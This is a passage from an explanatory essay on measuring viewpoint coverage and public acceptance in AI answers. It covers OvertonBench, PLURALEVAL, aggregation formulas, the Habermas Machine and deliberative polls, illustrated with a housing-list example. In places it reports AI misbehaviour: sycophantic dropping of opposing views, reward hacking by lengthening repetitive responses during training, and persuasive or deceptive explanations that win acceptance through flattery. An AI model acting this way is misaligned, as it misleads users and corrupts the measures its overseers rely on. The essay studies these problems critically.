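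A cluster can also be as small as one person. On a question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four views and scored 0.25, but its weighted score was 0.017, which is one person in a group of about 60. One person is hard to call a significant part of the population. With so few people per question, the benchmark is also likely to miss some views entirely. If 2% of Americans hold a view, the chance that a random group of 60 includes none of them is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

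The weighted score limits the damage from tiny clusters, but it also penalizes an answer only slightly for ignoring real minorities. In the housing example, a model could leave out a view that only newcomers hold and lose at most 10% of its weighted score. It makes sense to report both scores, along with the number of people who hold each view.

### A judge model in place of human raters

Asking the public about every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a judge model could predict people's ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and their ratings of seven answers, then had it predict their rating of an eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Predicting the average of the person's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the judge improved only slightly on using the human ratings alone.

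The headline result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores based on human ratings and those based on the judge, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The test covered only the 15 political questions. It also replaced human ratings with the judge's for one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. Ranking all eight models by their judge-based scores, using the figures in the paper, gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh on human ratings and would rank first on the judge's. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

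The judge is therefore more useful for placing one new model among models that people have already rated than for ranking a batch of unrated ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose that developers screen many versions of a model with the judge and keep the best four to six for a human study, which is close to the second use. The judge also can't be used on a new question until participants have rated other answers to it, because it relies on those ratings.

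The eight models date from around early 2025, and the scores for later models come from judge models. On the political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' judge gave 0.348 to Grok-4, 0.327 to GPT-5.1 and 0.188 to Gemini 3 Pro, so o4-mini stayed first with 0.362. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on an adjusted version of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, but they explicitly instructed it to present several perspectives, so its score isn't comparable with the original 0.35–0.41. None of these scores suggests that newer models cover most views by default.

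### Counting opinions in online discussions

People already argue about many of these questions online, so researchers can collect a list of views without a survey. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called PLURALEVAL, which splits comments from such discussions into single claims and groups the claims that make the same point. A language model then checks which of the resulting opinions an answer expresses. The dataset has about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities on economics, politics and everyday personal conflicts.

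Their most important finding is that coverage falls when users reveal what they believe. The models tend to drop opposing views, which is a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Suppose a housing applicant asks who should get the next vacant flat, and mentions that she has waited nine years and thinks it should go to whoever has waited longest. She may hear less of the case for putting need first than someone who asks the same question neutrally. OvertonBench can't detect this, because the models it tests answer each question without knowing anything about the participants.

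Models are also worse at judging which opinions are popular when the user reveals a belief. In one experiment, Mundada and colleagues had GPT-4.1 pick the more popular of two opinions from a thread, as measured by readers' votes. Its accuracy was 77.4% when the user expressed no belief and 71.2% when the user expressed one.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that measuring coverage over a set of responses misses cases where all the views can appear somewhere in a model's behaviour while each user sees mostly their own. PLURALEVAL has a similar problem. One of its peer reviewers pointed out that the main experiment counts the views a model covers over several sampled answers, although a real user normally gets only one.

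The automated matching is fairly rough. The language model agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs, and its mistakes were mostly lenient, such as accepting an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. Mundada and colleagues reply that comparisons between models still hold because this affects every model, but that is true only if it affects them all equally. A model that writes vague answers touching on many topics could benefit more than one that states each view precisely.

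Another reviewer objected to the lack of evidence that people find higher-scoring answers more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues reply that raters would have to know all the views in a discussion before they could judge. OvertonBench avoids this problem because each person answers only about their own view. That seems to me a strong reason to prefer its approach where researchers can afford it.

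An answer can mention a view but give it little attention. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) scored models on whether they mentioned the relevant competing values in medical cases and, separately, on how evenly they spread their attention among them. Models averaged 0.86 on the first measure and 0.61 on the second. Equal attention isn't always desirable, since one value may matter far more than the others in a given case. But a patient whose main concern gets half a sentence may reasonably feel that the answer ignored it.

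### Why coverage needs a second number

A model can raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, which is the share of the model's views that people actually support. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set of views in the answer:

Coverage = |H ∩ M| / |H|

Validity = |H ∩ M| / |M|

The symbol ∩ picks out the views that are in both sets. Suppose residents hold four views about what should decide places on the housing list: waiting time, need, a points system that combines the two, or priority for people who work in the city. One answer presents waiting time, need and a lottery, but no resident supports a lottery. Another lists ten positions, including all four of the residents' views.

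| Answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Three views, two of them supported | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Ten views, four of them supported | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The padded answer has perfect coverage, but most of the viewpoints it lists have no supporters among the residents, which lowers its validity. Researchers often combine two such numbers into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Both answers here have an F1 score of 0.57 despite the large difference between them, so it is better to report coverage and validity separately.

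The validity formula counts a view as padding if nobody in the sample mentioned it, even if people would support it. For example, nobody in the sample brought up a lottery, but it is a reasonable way to share out scarce flats, and residents might support it if somebody suggested it. Researchers should therefore collect the views people volunteer and also ask people to judge the model's additional views before rejecting them.

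Both formulas also depend on counting views correctly. A position stated in three different ways should count as one view, but language models may miss this kind of repetition. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, finds that language models tend to overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. An automated scorer with this weakness would give higher scores to answers that repeat the same view in different words.

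### How much could people cover?

The maximum OvertonScore is 1.0, but a single readable answer may not be able to achieve it. The benchmark has no human-written answers, so it can't show how far the models fall below a good human writer. The framework in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) includes a human comparison. It applies to open-ended tasks where each person gives one response, so it compares a set of model outputs with a set of human ones.

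They split the human responses into two equal samples and use the first as the reference. An embedding model turns every response into a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A response counts as reached if at least one model output lies within a set distance of it. Yang and colleagues then calculate two figures:

LLM coverage = (human responses that the model reaches) / (all human responses in the reference sample)

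In-boundary rate = (model outputs close to some human response) / (all model outputs)

These measures play roles similar to coverage and validity. In the worked example, four people suggest uses for a rope: two would lasso cattle, one would make a swing and one would wear it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using it as a lash. Its suggestions resemble three of the four human responses, so its coverage is 3/4. Two of its three suggestions resemble a human response, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3.

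The second human sample is put through the same calculation as the models, as a benchmark for how much of the reference an equally large group of people would cover. Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: finding new uses for objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

| Task | Models' average coverage | Coverage by other people |
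|---|---|---|
| New uses for objects | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The models' in-boundary rates averaged 0.94 to 0.98, slightly higher than people's rates of 0.90 to 0.93. Almost everything the models wrote resembled something a person had written, but their answers clustered in the same part of the range. A check on validity alone would not have detected this clustering.

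The gap was widest for unusual responses. In fan fiction, the models missed passages with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books more often than passages with familiar characters, settings and dialogue. When the task was to think of new uses for objects, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, increased average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50. It also lowered the in-boundary rate from 0.97 to 0.92, so some of the extra variety was unlike anything people had written.

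The gap between model and human coverage depends on how close two responses must be to count as a match. For fan fiction, the models' coverage was 36% of the human figure with a strict distance and 70% with a generous one, and it stayed below the human figure at every distance tested. A bigger limitation for measuring moral or political pluralism is that two responses can be close in meaning and still disagree. "The city should house newcomers first" and "the city should house newcomers last" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding model could place them close together. The method is probably more reliable for comparing stories and ideas than for separating opposing positions on a policy.

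### Matching how common each view is

A model can cover every view and still misrepresent how many people hold each one. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped sentences from human book reviews by the point they made, then checked how often each point appeared in reviews by language models. Some models covered nearly the full range of points, but rarer points still appeared too seldom.

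One measure of distributional pluralism is the total variation distance, used earlier to compare groups:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) is the share of people who choose answer y, and Q(y) is the model's share. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 when the two have no answers in common. It can be read as the share of responses that would have to change for the model to match the people.

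Wu and Bodhwani use an invented case to show that a small distance between people's answers and a model's can hide a missing view. People split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among three answers, and a model splits 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The distance is ½(0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which looks like a good match, but the model never gives the third answer, which one person in ten holds. A model that split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have the same distance, although it gives all three answers.

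Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Majer and colleagues use, is more sensitive to the missing view. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ A) + ½ KL(Q ‖ A), where A = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ A) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/A(y)). The result is about 0.040 for the model that drops the third view and about 0.007 for the one that keeps it. The order is sensible, but 0.040 is still small, and a reader who saw only the score would not know that a view was missing. Calculating KL(P ‖ Q) directly would flag the missing view, because it is infinite whenever the model gives no weight to an answer that somebody chose, but it is infinite even if only one respondent chose that answer. The simplest solution is to report a distance together with a list of the views that the model never gives.

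Listing the views a model expresses requires enough sampled answers. If a model gives a certain view 10% of the time, there is about a 12% chance that 20 sampled answers won't include it (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and the researcher would wrongly report that the model never expresses it. Wu and Bodhwani add that sampling answers, reading off a model's probabilities for each option and asking it to estimate percentages can all give different distributions, so a study has to state which method it used.

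### Training a model to cover more views

Once coverage is a number, developers can train models to increase it. Fu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded three things:

Reward = coverage reward (up to 1.5) + uniqueness reward (up to 0.3) + format reward (up to 0.2)

The coverage reward depends on the share of reference views that the response matches. A similarity model matches the views, and each view in the response can match at most one reference view, so one broad sentence can't earn credit for several. The uniqueness reward depends on the share of the response's views that are distinct from each other.

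The training improved the scores. On the adjusted version of OvertonBench, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 before training, when Fu and colleagues explicitly asked it for several perspectives, and 0.428 after training, when they didn't ask. That is close to the 0.441 of GPT-5.4, a much larger model. Three smaller models gained between 0.03 and 0.05. On Fu and colleagues' own test set, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2, but the trained model had an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of reference views.

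Fu and colleagues also trained a model without the uniqueness reward. After about 20 training steps, its responses kept getting longer, while response length stayed stable with the full reward. They interpret this as reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The longer responses contained more repetition and covered no more of the reference views. On questions with five reference views, 91.4% of views were distinct without the uniqueness reward and 97.7% with it, while coverage was almost the same.

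The uniqueness reward discourages repetition, but the reward has no equivalent of validity, so a model isn't penalized for adding a position nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others in the response. The reference views are also a weak stand-in for public opinion, because a language model wrote them and people only reviewed them. Language models also scored the answers in both tests, so the results don't show whether people would feel better represented by the trained models' answers.

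## Turning individual acceptance into a score across groups

The city in the housing example has to adopt one rule, and some people will dislike whichever one it picks. Researchers can ask those affected whether they accept each rule and combine the replies into a score. The wording of the question and the choice of formula can each change which rule scores highest. People may also accept a decision for reasons that have little to do with its merits, and researchers can't tell this from the score alone.

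### What researchers ask

A long-settled resident might prefer rule P, which puts waiting time first, to rule Q, which puts need first. She could live with Q but would fight a lottery. The city records only P if it asks which rules she supports, but both P and Q if it asks which she could live with. A ranking puts P first, Q second and the lottery third, but doesn't show that the lottery is the only one she finds unacceptable. If every resident has a veto, she uses hers on the lottery, and the data don't show that she prefers P to Q.

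Someone who hates every option can still rank them, so ranking an option first doesn't imply accepting it. In the earlier example, 90% of newcomers supported Q when they had to choose between P and Q. Suppose the city now asks whether they could accept Q if it became the rule, and only 60% say yes. Then at least 30% of newcomers prefer Q to P but don't accept Q, and presumably they don't accept P either.

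A veto comes closest to the principle of public justification, since one person can block a rule. But the principle concerns the reasons people have, which a veto doesn't record. A resident can block a fair rule out of spite, or to bargain for something else.

### Three formulas and two winners

Suppose the city asks everyone whether they could accept each rule, and gets these results:

| | Group A (60% of people) | Group B (30%) | Group C (10%) |
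|---|---|---|---|
| Accept rule P | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Accept rule Q | 65% | 65% | 60% |

The population mean for P is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70. The city could also score each rule by the lowest acceptance rate among the three groups, or by the product of the three rates.

| Formula | Rule P | Rule Q |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| Least accepting group | 0.10 | 0.60 |
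| Product across groups | 0.045 | 0.254 |

P wins on the mean, and Q wins easily on the other two.

Taking the mean is a utilitarian way to combine acceptance across people. Everyone counts equally, and one person's acceptance can make up for another's rejection. Group A is large and likes P, so the newcomers' near-total opposition lowers P's mean score very little.

Scoring by the least accepting group gives priority to whoever is most dissatisfied. People often call this approach Rawlsian, but Rawls was concerned with those who have the worst prospects in life, and they may not be the ones who object most. If the city stopped letting its own staff jump the queue, the staff might be the least accepting group, and scoring this way would favor letting them keep that privilege.

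Multiplying the groups' acceptance rates together favours gains in groups with low acceptance but still gives some credit for gains elsewhere. Doubling acceptance in any one group doubles the score, so raising acceptance among newcomers from 10% to 20% counts as much as raising it in another group from 40% to 80%.

The minimum and the product both depend on how the analyst divides people into groups. If the analyst merges groups B and C, (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1)/0.4 = 40% of the merged group accept P, so P's minimum rises from 0.10 to 0.40 although nobody has changed their mind. Q's product was more than five times P's before the merger, but afterwards the products are 0.41 for Q and 0.36 for P. The population mean stays the same.

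The product also falls as the number of groups grows. If 70% of every group accepts a rule, the product is 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. Researchers can compare studies by taking the nth root of a product across n groups, which gives 0.70 in both cases.

### One formula from the mean to the minimum

Sorensen and colleagues, in *Position*, put these options into a single formula as part of what they call a jury-pluralistic benchmark. The jury is a set of people j₁, …, jₙ chosen to represent some population, and each juror gives a score to a model's answer. The benchmark measures every juror's score explicitly and combines them with a welfare function:

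w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how strongly the result penalises inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the benchmark uses the nth root of the product instead. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score on the jury.

To apply this to the housing rules, let each person's score be the acceptance rate in their group:

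| α | Rule P | Rule Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.60 |

P wins when α is below about two thirds, and Q wins above that. The city can't learn the right α from an acceptance survey, because that is a moral question. But researchers can report where the winner changes, so that readers with different moral views can each see which option wins under their own.

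The formula behaves differently if each juror only says yes or no, scored as 1 or 0. For any α below 1, the result is p^(1/(1−α)), where p is the share who say yes, so the rule with more support always wins. When α is 1 or more, a single no makes the result zero. Protecting minorities without giving every juror a veto therefore requires graded answers or sorting people into groups first.

People may use a graded scale differently, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. One person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9. Anyone who knows that the formula gives more weight to low scores also has a reason to exaggerate their disapproval.

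*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a similar family of formulas for groups. Its process ranks proposals by support in the least supportive group, but it also offers milder options, such as weighting each group by the square root of its size. In the housing example, Q then scores 0.64 and P scores 0.61, so even modest extra weight for small groups changes the winner.

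### Group-informed consensus

The product rule is already in use on Polis, an online platform where participants post short comments and vote on each other's. The software sorts people into opinion groups according to how they voted. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines a comment's score as the product, across all groups, of the estimated chance that a random member agrees with it:

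Group-informed consensus = Π (A + 1)/(N + 2)

Here Π means "multiply across the groups", A is the number of people in a group who agreed, and N is the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 prevent division by zero and give a group with no votes a neutral score of 1/2.

Suppose 120 people from group A, 60 from group B and 20 from group C vote on the housing rules, in line with the percentages above.

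Rule P: 109/122 × 31/62 × 3/22 = 0.061

Rule Q: 79/122 × 40/62 × 13/22 = 0.247

The result is close to the simple product, but the added numbers pull small groups' acceptance rates towards 1/2, which makes their opposition look weaker than it is. Two of the 20 newcomers accept P, which is 10%, but the formula uses 3/22, or about 14%.

The score is meant to stop large groups from outvoting small ones. Without the added numbers, a comment with 75% support in each of three groups scores 0.42, while one with unanimous support in two groups and 5% in the third scores 0.05. The Computational Democracy Project notes that scores can vary significantly depending on how the software forms the groups.

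The votes aren't a random sample either. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* that the platform is more likely to show a comment if it is new, seems likely to build consensus or would help place people on the map of opinion. This is a sensible way to run a discussion, but it means different comments get votes from different people.

### Giving each large group a statement

A group can sometimes use several statements instead of a single text that everyone can accept. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a slate of statements and ask whether the slate represents people in proportion to their numbers. They call their standard balanced justified representation.

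With n people and k statements, each statement must represent about n/k people. The slate meets the standard if there is a way to assign people to statements so that no group has all three of these features:

- It contains at least n/k people.
- Some possible statement would get a rating of at least θ from every member.
- Every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

Suppose 12 residents get three statements, so each statement represents four people. Six residents want priority based on waiting time, four want it based on need, and two want it for people who work in the city. A slate of three statements about waiting time fails the guarantee, because the four residents who care about need are enough to deserve a statement and would all rate one about need above those three. Replacing one of the three with a statement about need fixes this. The other two residents still have no statement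 of their own, but the guarantee doesn't cover a group that small.

Newcomers make up 10% of those affected, so by the same arithmetic the guarantee would cover them only if the slate had at least ten statements and they agreed with one another. The guarantee is also fairly weak for groups that do qualify, because one well-represented member is enough to satisfy it, even if the others are poorly matched.

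Fish and colleagues prove that a process can always meet the standard if it can perfectly predict people's ratings and write the best statement for a group. To test how close a real language model comes, they collected detailed opinions on abortion from 100 US residents in August 2024 and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. The model's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put pairs of differing ratings in the right order 87% of the time.

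A second sample of 100 people then rated the five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is impressive for five short texts, but the result is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to assign people and to measure how well the statements fit them.

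Feeling well represented is also different from accepting a decision. Someone who opposes abortion can find their view perfectly expressed in one of the five statements and still reject the law that follows. A slate could give the city a fair picture of what residents think about the housing list, but the city would still need another way to choose which rule to adopt.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system built to maximise acceptance is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which looks for one statement that a whole group will endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating in ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with a total of 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

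Groups of about five people privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The Schulze method, a ranked-choice voting rule, then picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The participants rated and ranked several statements produced this way and critiqued their favourite. The system used the critiques to write new versions, which the participants also judged.

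An earlier version of the system used welfare functions like the one above to combine predicted scores. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay on the project, explains that rankings avoid the need to compare the strength of different people's preferences and give participants less to gain by exaggerating.

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for statements their group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements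 summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

The comparison shows that the system can beat briefly trained amateurs at a writing task, but not how it would do against professional mediators or people who could talk to the group.

People might prefer a revised statement just because they had put effort into improving it. To check this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then judge statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received those critiques. People preferred the statements that took their critiques into account. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the system did more than repeat the majority's view.

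Opinions within the groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. Majorities grew more often than minorities, in 29–32% of rounds compared with 20–26%. In a control experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change.

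The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people, who met online for three weekly sessions. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. These participants heard no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so many of them could endorse a statement based on a mistake they shared.

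Later work has focused on larger groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that maximising endorsement among many people could produce short, bland statements. It suggests splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf so that they spend less time reading and writing. A score from this system would measure what the representatives endorse, so researchers would still need to check whether the people themselves accept the result.

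### Liking a statement and reasoning together

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that these rankings can't show whether any deliberation took place. High rankings could result from participants engaging with each other's reasons and reaching common ground, or from the model finding wording that nobody minded. Flechtner suggests adding a measure such as the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people who agree on the considerations also tend to agree on what to do.

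The control experiments only partly answer this. The critique experiment shows that the statements improved when the system took account of objections, so the system did more than add soothing language. But participants never spoke to each other, and in 60% of rounds they said their view hadn't changed. Groups also converged in a similar way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that much of the convergence may come from a well-written statement, whoever writes it.

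The best reply is that the system has a more modest goal. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement might say that the group agrees the housing list needs reform but disagrees about how much waiting time should count. Such a statement would be material for further discussion, and people's endorsement of it is good evidence that it is a fair place to start. Flechtner also concedes that people who see democracy mainly as a way of combining preferences might care less about the reasoning that comes first.

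This reply works only if everyone treats the statement as a draft, so it fails if a government presents the statement as the considered will of the people. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which describes the earlier version of the system, warned that someone could pass off a consensus statement as unanimous and misrepresent the minority. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from several critiques of the Habermas Machine that participants also need to be able to trace how the system used their contributions, and to contest and change the result.

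### Acceptance that has little to do with the decision

If the AI system that makes a decision also explains it, a high acceptance score may partly measure how persuasive the system is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, leading AI models were better at changing political attitudes than expert human persuaders, including professional canvassers.

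Persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour. A city that measured acceptance by how few applicants appealed could therefore be measuring persuasion too.

Tessler and colleagues looked for something similar in their online assembly by testing whether groups moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no statistically significant link, but the estimated effect was positive, so the test doesn't rule out a modest influence.

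Trust in the machine could also matter, since the participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the study. They argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective and misunderstood the choices behind its design.

Flattery can raise acceptance more easily than argument can. A letter that praises an applicant's patience may make her feel better about her place on the list without explaining why she was placed there.

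The low expectations that Gabriel warns about are harder to detect. Newcomers who expect little may accept a rule that long-settled residents would reject in the same position, so a city could even improve its score by teaching people to expect less. Scoring by the least accepting group doesn't prevent this, because these newcomers don't appear as that group.

### Empty explanations

The form of a reason can influence people even when the reason has no content. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. People agreed more often if the person added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. The empty reason worked for a small favour but not for a larger one. Researchers call such reasons placebic.

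Studies of empty explanations for automated decisions have had mixed results. According to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), one experiment found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. Another found that they raised trust when people thought the explanation came from a human, but not from a machine. A third found that in content moderation, they reduced perceived bias only for human moderators.

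*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations did not raise users' reported trust in any condition. Explanations lowered trust in a highly accurate classifier and made no difference for a very poor one. For a moderately accurate classifier, only explanations that misrepresented how it worked reduced trust significantly. This suggests that people notice some bad explanations, at least when they can see the system's mistakes. A housing applicant may not notice them, because applicants usually see one decision and have nothing to compare it with.

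Fluent explanations from current models may be harder to resist. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people feel they understood an AI system's decisions better and trust the system more. In the study's analysis, the feeling of understanding accounted for part of the link between the explanations and trust, but that feeling can be mistaken. The title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) indicates that false explanations can persuade people more than honest ones.

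Most of these experiments measured trust in a system or agreement with it, and the decisions didn't affect the participants' own lives. They show that explanations can change people's responses regardless of how good the explanations are, but not how large the effect would be for someone waiting for a home.

### Holding the decision fixed

The city could measure this effect directly by keeping the decision the same and changing only the reasons. Suppose it recruits people from groups A, B and C and gives each of them a realistic but invented case, so that nobody receives a misleading letter about their own home. Everyone with the same case gets the same place on the list under rule P. The city then randomly assigns one of four letters:

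| Letter | What it contains |
|---|---|
| No reason | The applicant's place on the list, and neutral information about the housing office |
| Empty reason | "You are in this position because this is where the system ranked you" |
| Accurate reason | The rule, the facts the system used, and the city's actual case for putting waiting time first |
| Persuasive reason | A letter that a language model wrote to win acceptance, using flattery and misleading arguments |

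The letters should have the same length and layout. The neutral information in the first letter acts as a placebo, like the unrelated video that some participants watched in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared AI persuasion with that placebo and with human advocates.

Suppose newcomers accept the decision 10% of the time with no reason, 18% with the empty reason, 20% with the accurate one and 35% with the persuasive one. The accurate letter would then raise acceptance by 10 points, 8 from receiving any explanation at all and only 2 from the letter's content. Sending everyone in group C the persuasive letter would raise P's minimum score from 0.10 to 0.35 without changing the rule or anyone's place on the list.

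The accurate letter might also lower acceptance. A newcomer who learns that the rule will keep her near the bottom for years may object to a decision she would otherwise have accepted. Her acceptance would then have depended on not knowing how the rule worked, so the lower figure is the better guide to what she has reason to accept.

The city would need about 400 people per letter in each group, or 4,800 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two letters when acceptance is around 50%. A third of them would have to be newcomers, who make up only a tenth of those affected.

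The city could use the same design to test whether acceptance depends on low expectations. It could tell a random half of the participants what similar cities offer and how to appeal, then see whether acceptance falls. It could also present the best argument against the rule and ask everyone again, since people who still accept the rule after hearing a good objection are less likely to be doing so out of ignorance or because they were charmed.

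Participants should rate the quality of the reasons separately from whether they accept the decision, as Tessler and colleagues' participants did for group statements. A misleading letter may still get high quality ratings from the people it misled. The experiment can show how much a letter's content affects acceptance, but the researchers need another way to judge whether its reasons are good.

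## Using deliberative polls as a standard of comparison

To find out what people would accept if they knew more, researchers can give them facts and arguments, let them talk to people who disagree, and then ask again. The political scientist James Fishkin turned this idea into a method called the deliberative poll in the 1980s. AI companies have used it to consult the public about chatbots and AI agents, and researchers have begun to use the results as a standard for judging AI systems.

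### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll has seven steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a survey, typically by rating policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
3. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks the materials for balance and accuracy.
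4. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups. In Stanford's online polls, software does the moderating: it manages the speaking queue, nudges quiet people to talk and steps in when someone is rude.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in front of all the participants.
6. Participants answer the survey again.
7. A control group answers both surveys without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

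In October 2023, Meta and Stanford brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend to discuss how AI chatbots should behave (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Each country had its own deliberative poll, held in its own language.

The sample was less random than ideal. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its panels, which people choose to join, and 5,476 said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. About 9% of those interviewed took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and consider them generalisable to each country's population. But weighting can't correct for participants being unusually interested in AI or willing to spend a weekend taking part.

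The control group helps with part of this problem, because its members had also said they were interested. But only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the two groups may still have differed. In Germany, their opinions differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the discussions began.

To estimate the effect of deliberation, researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

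Effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average support fell from 5.11 to 4.15, while support in the control group, which held no discussions, fell from 5.14 to 4.77. The estimated effect of deliberation is therefore (4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.59. The control group's fall was more than a third as large as the participants'.

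Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 effects were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance alone. Deliberation changed some opinions, but most of the effects were too small to distinguish from noise. Chang and colleagues point out that an unchanged opinion can still be informative, because the participants kept it after hearing the arguments against it.

### Why considered opinion might be a better standard

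Many people have no settled opinion about new technology. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a Meta forum in which 319 Americans discussed AI glasses in November 2025. Before the discussions, 13% gave no opinion on whether the glasses should choose what to record without asking the wearer. Afterwards only 4% gave none, and opposition had risen from 55% to 73%. A developer who relied on the first survey would have underestimated how many people would object after thinking about it.

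*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives three reasons for using deliberative polls as a standard. First, people who disagree about taxes can still agree that hearing both sides is a fair way to form an opinion, so nobody has to decide in advance which opinion is correct. Second, participants learn facts and objections they would otherwise miss. Third, participants who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise good reasons, which respects their autonomy.

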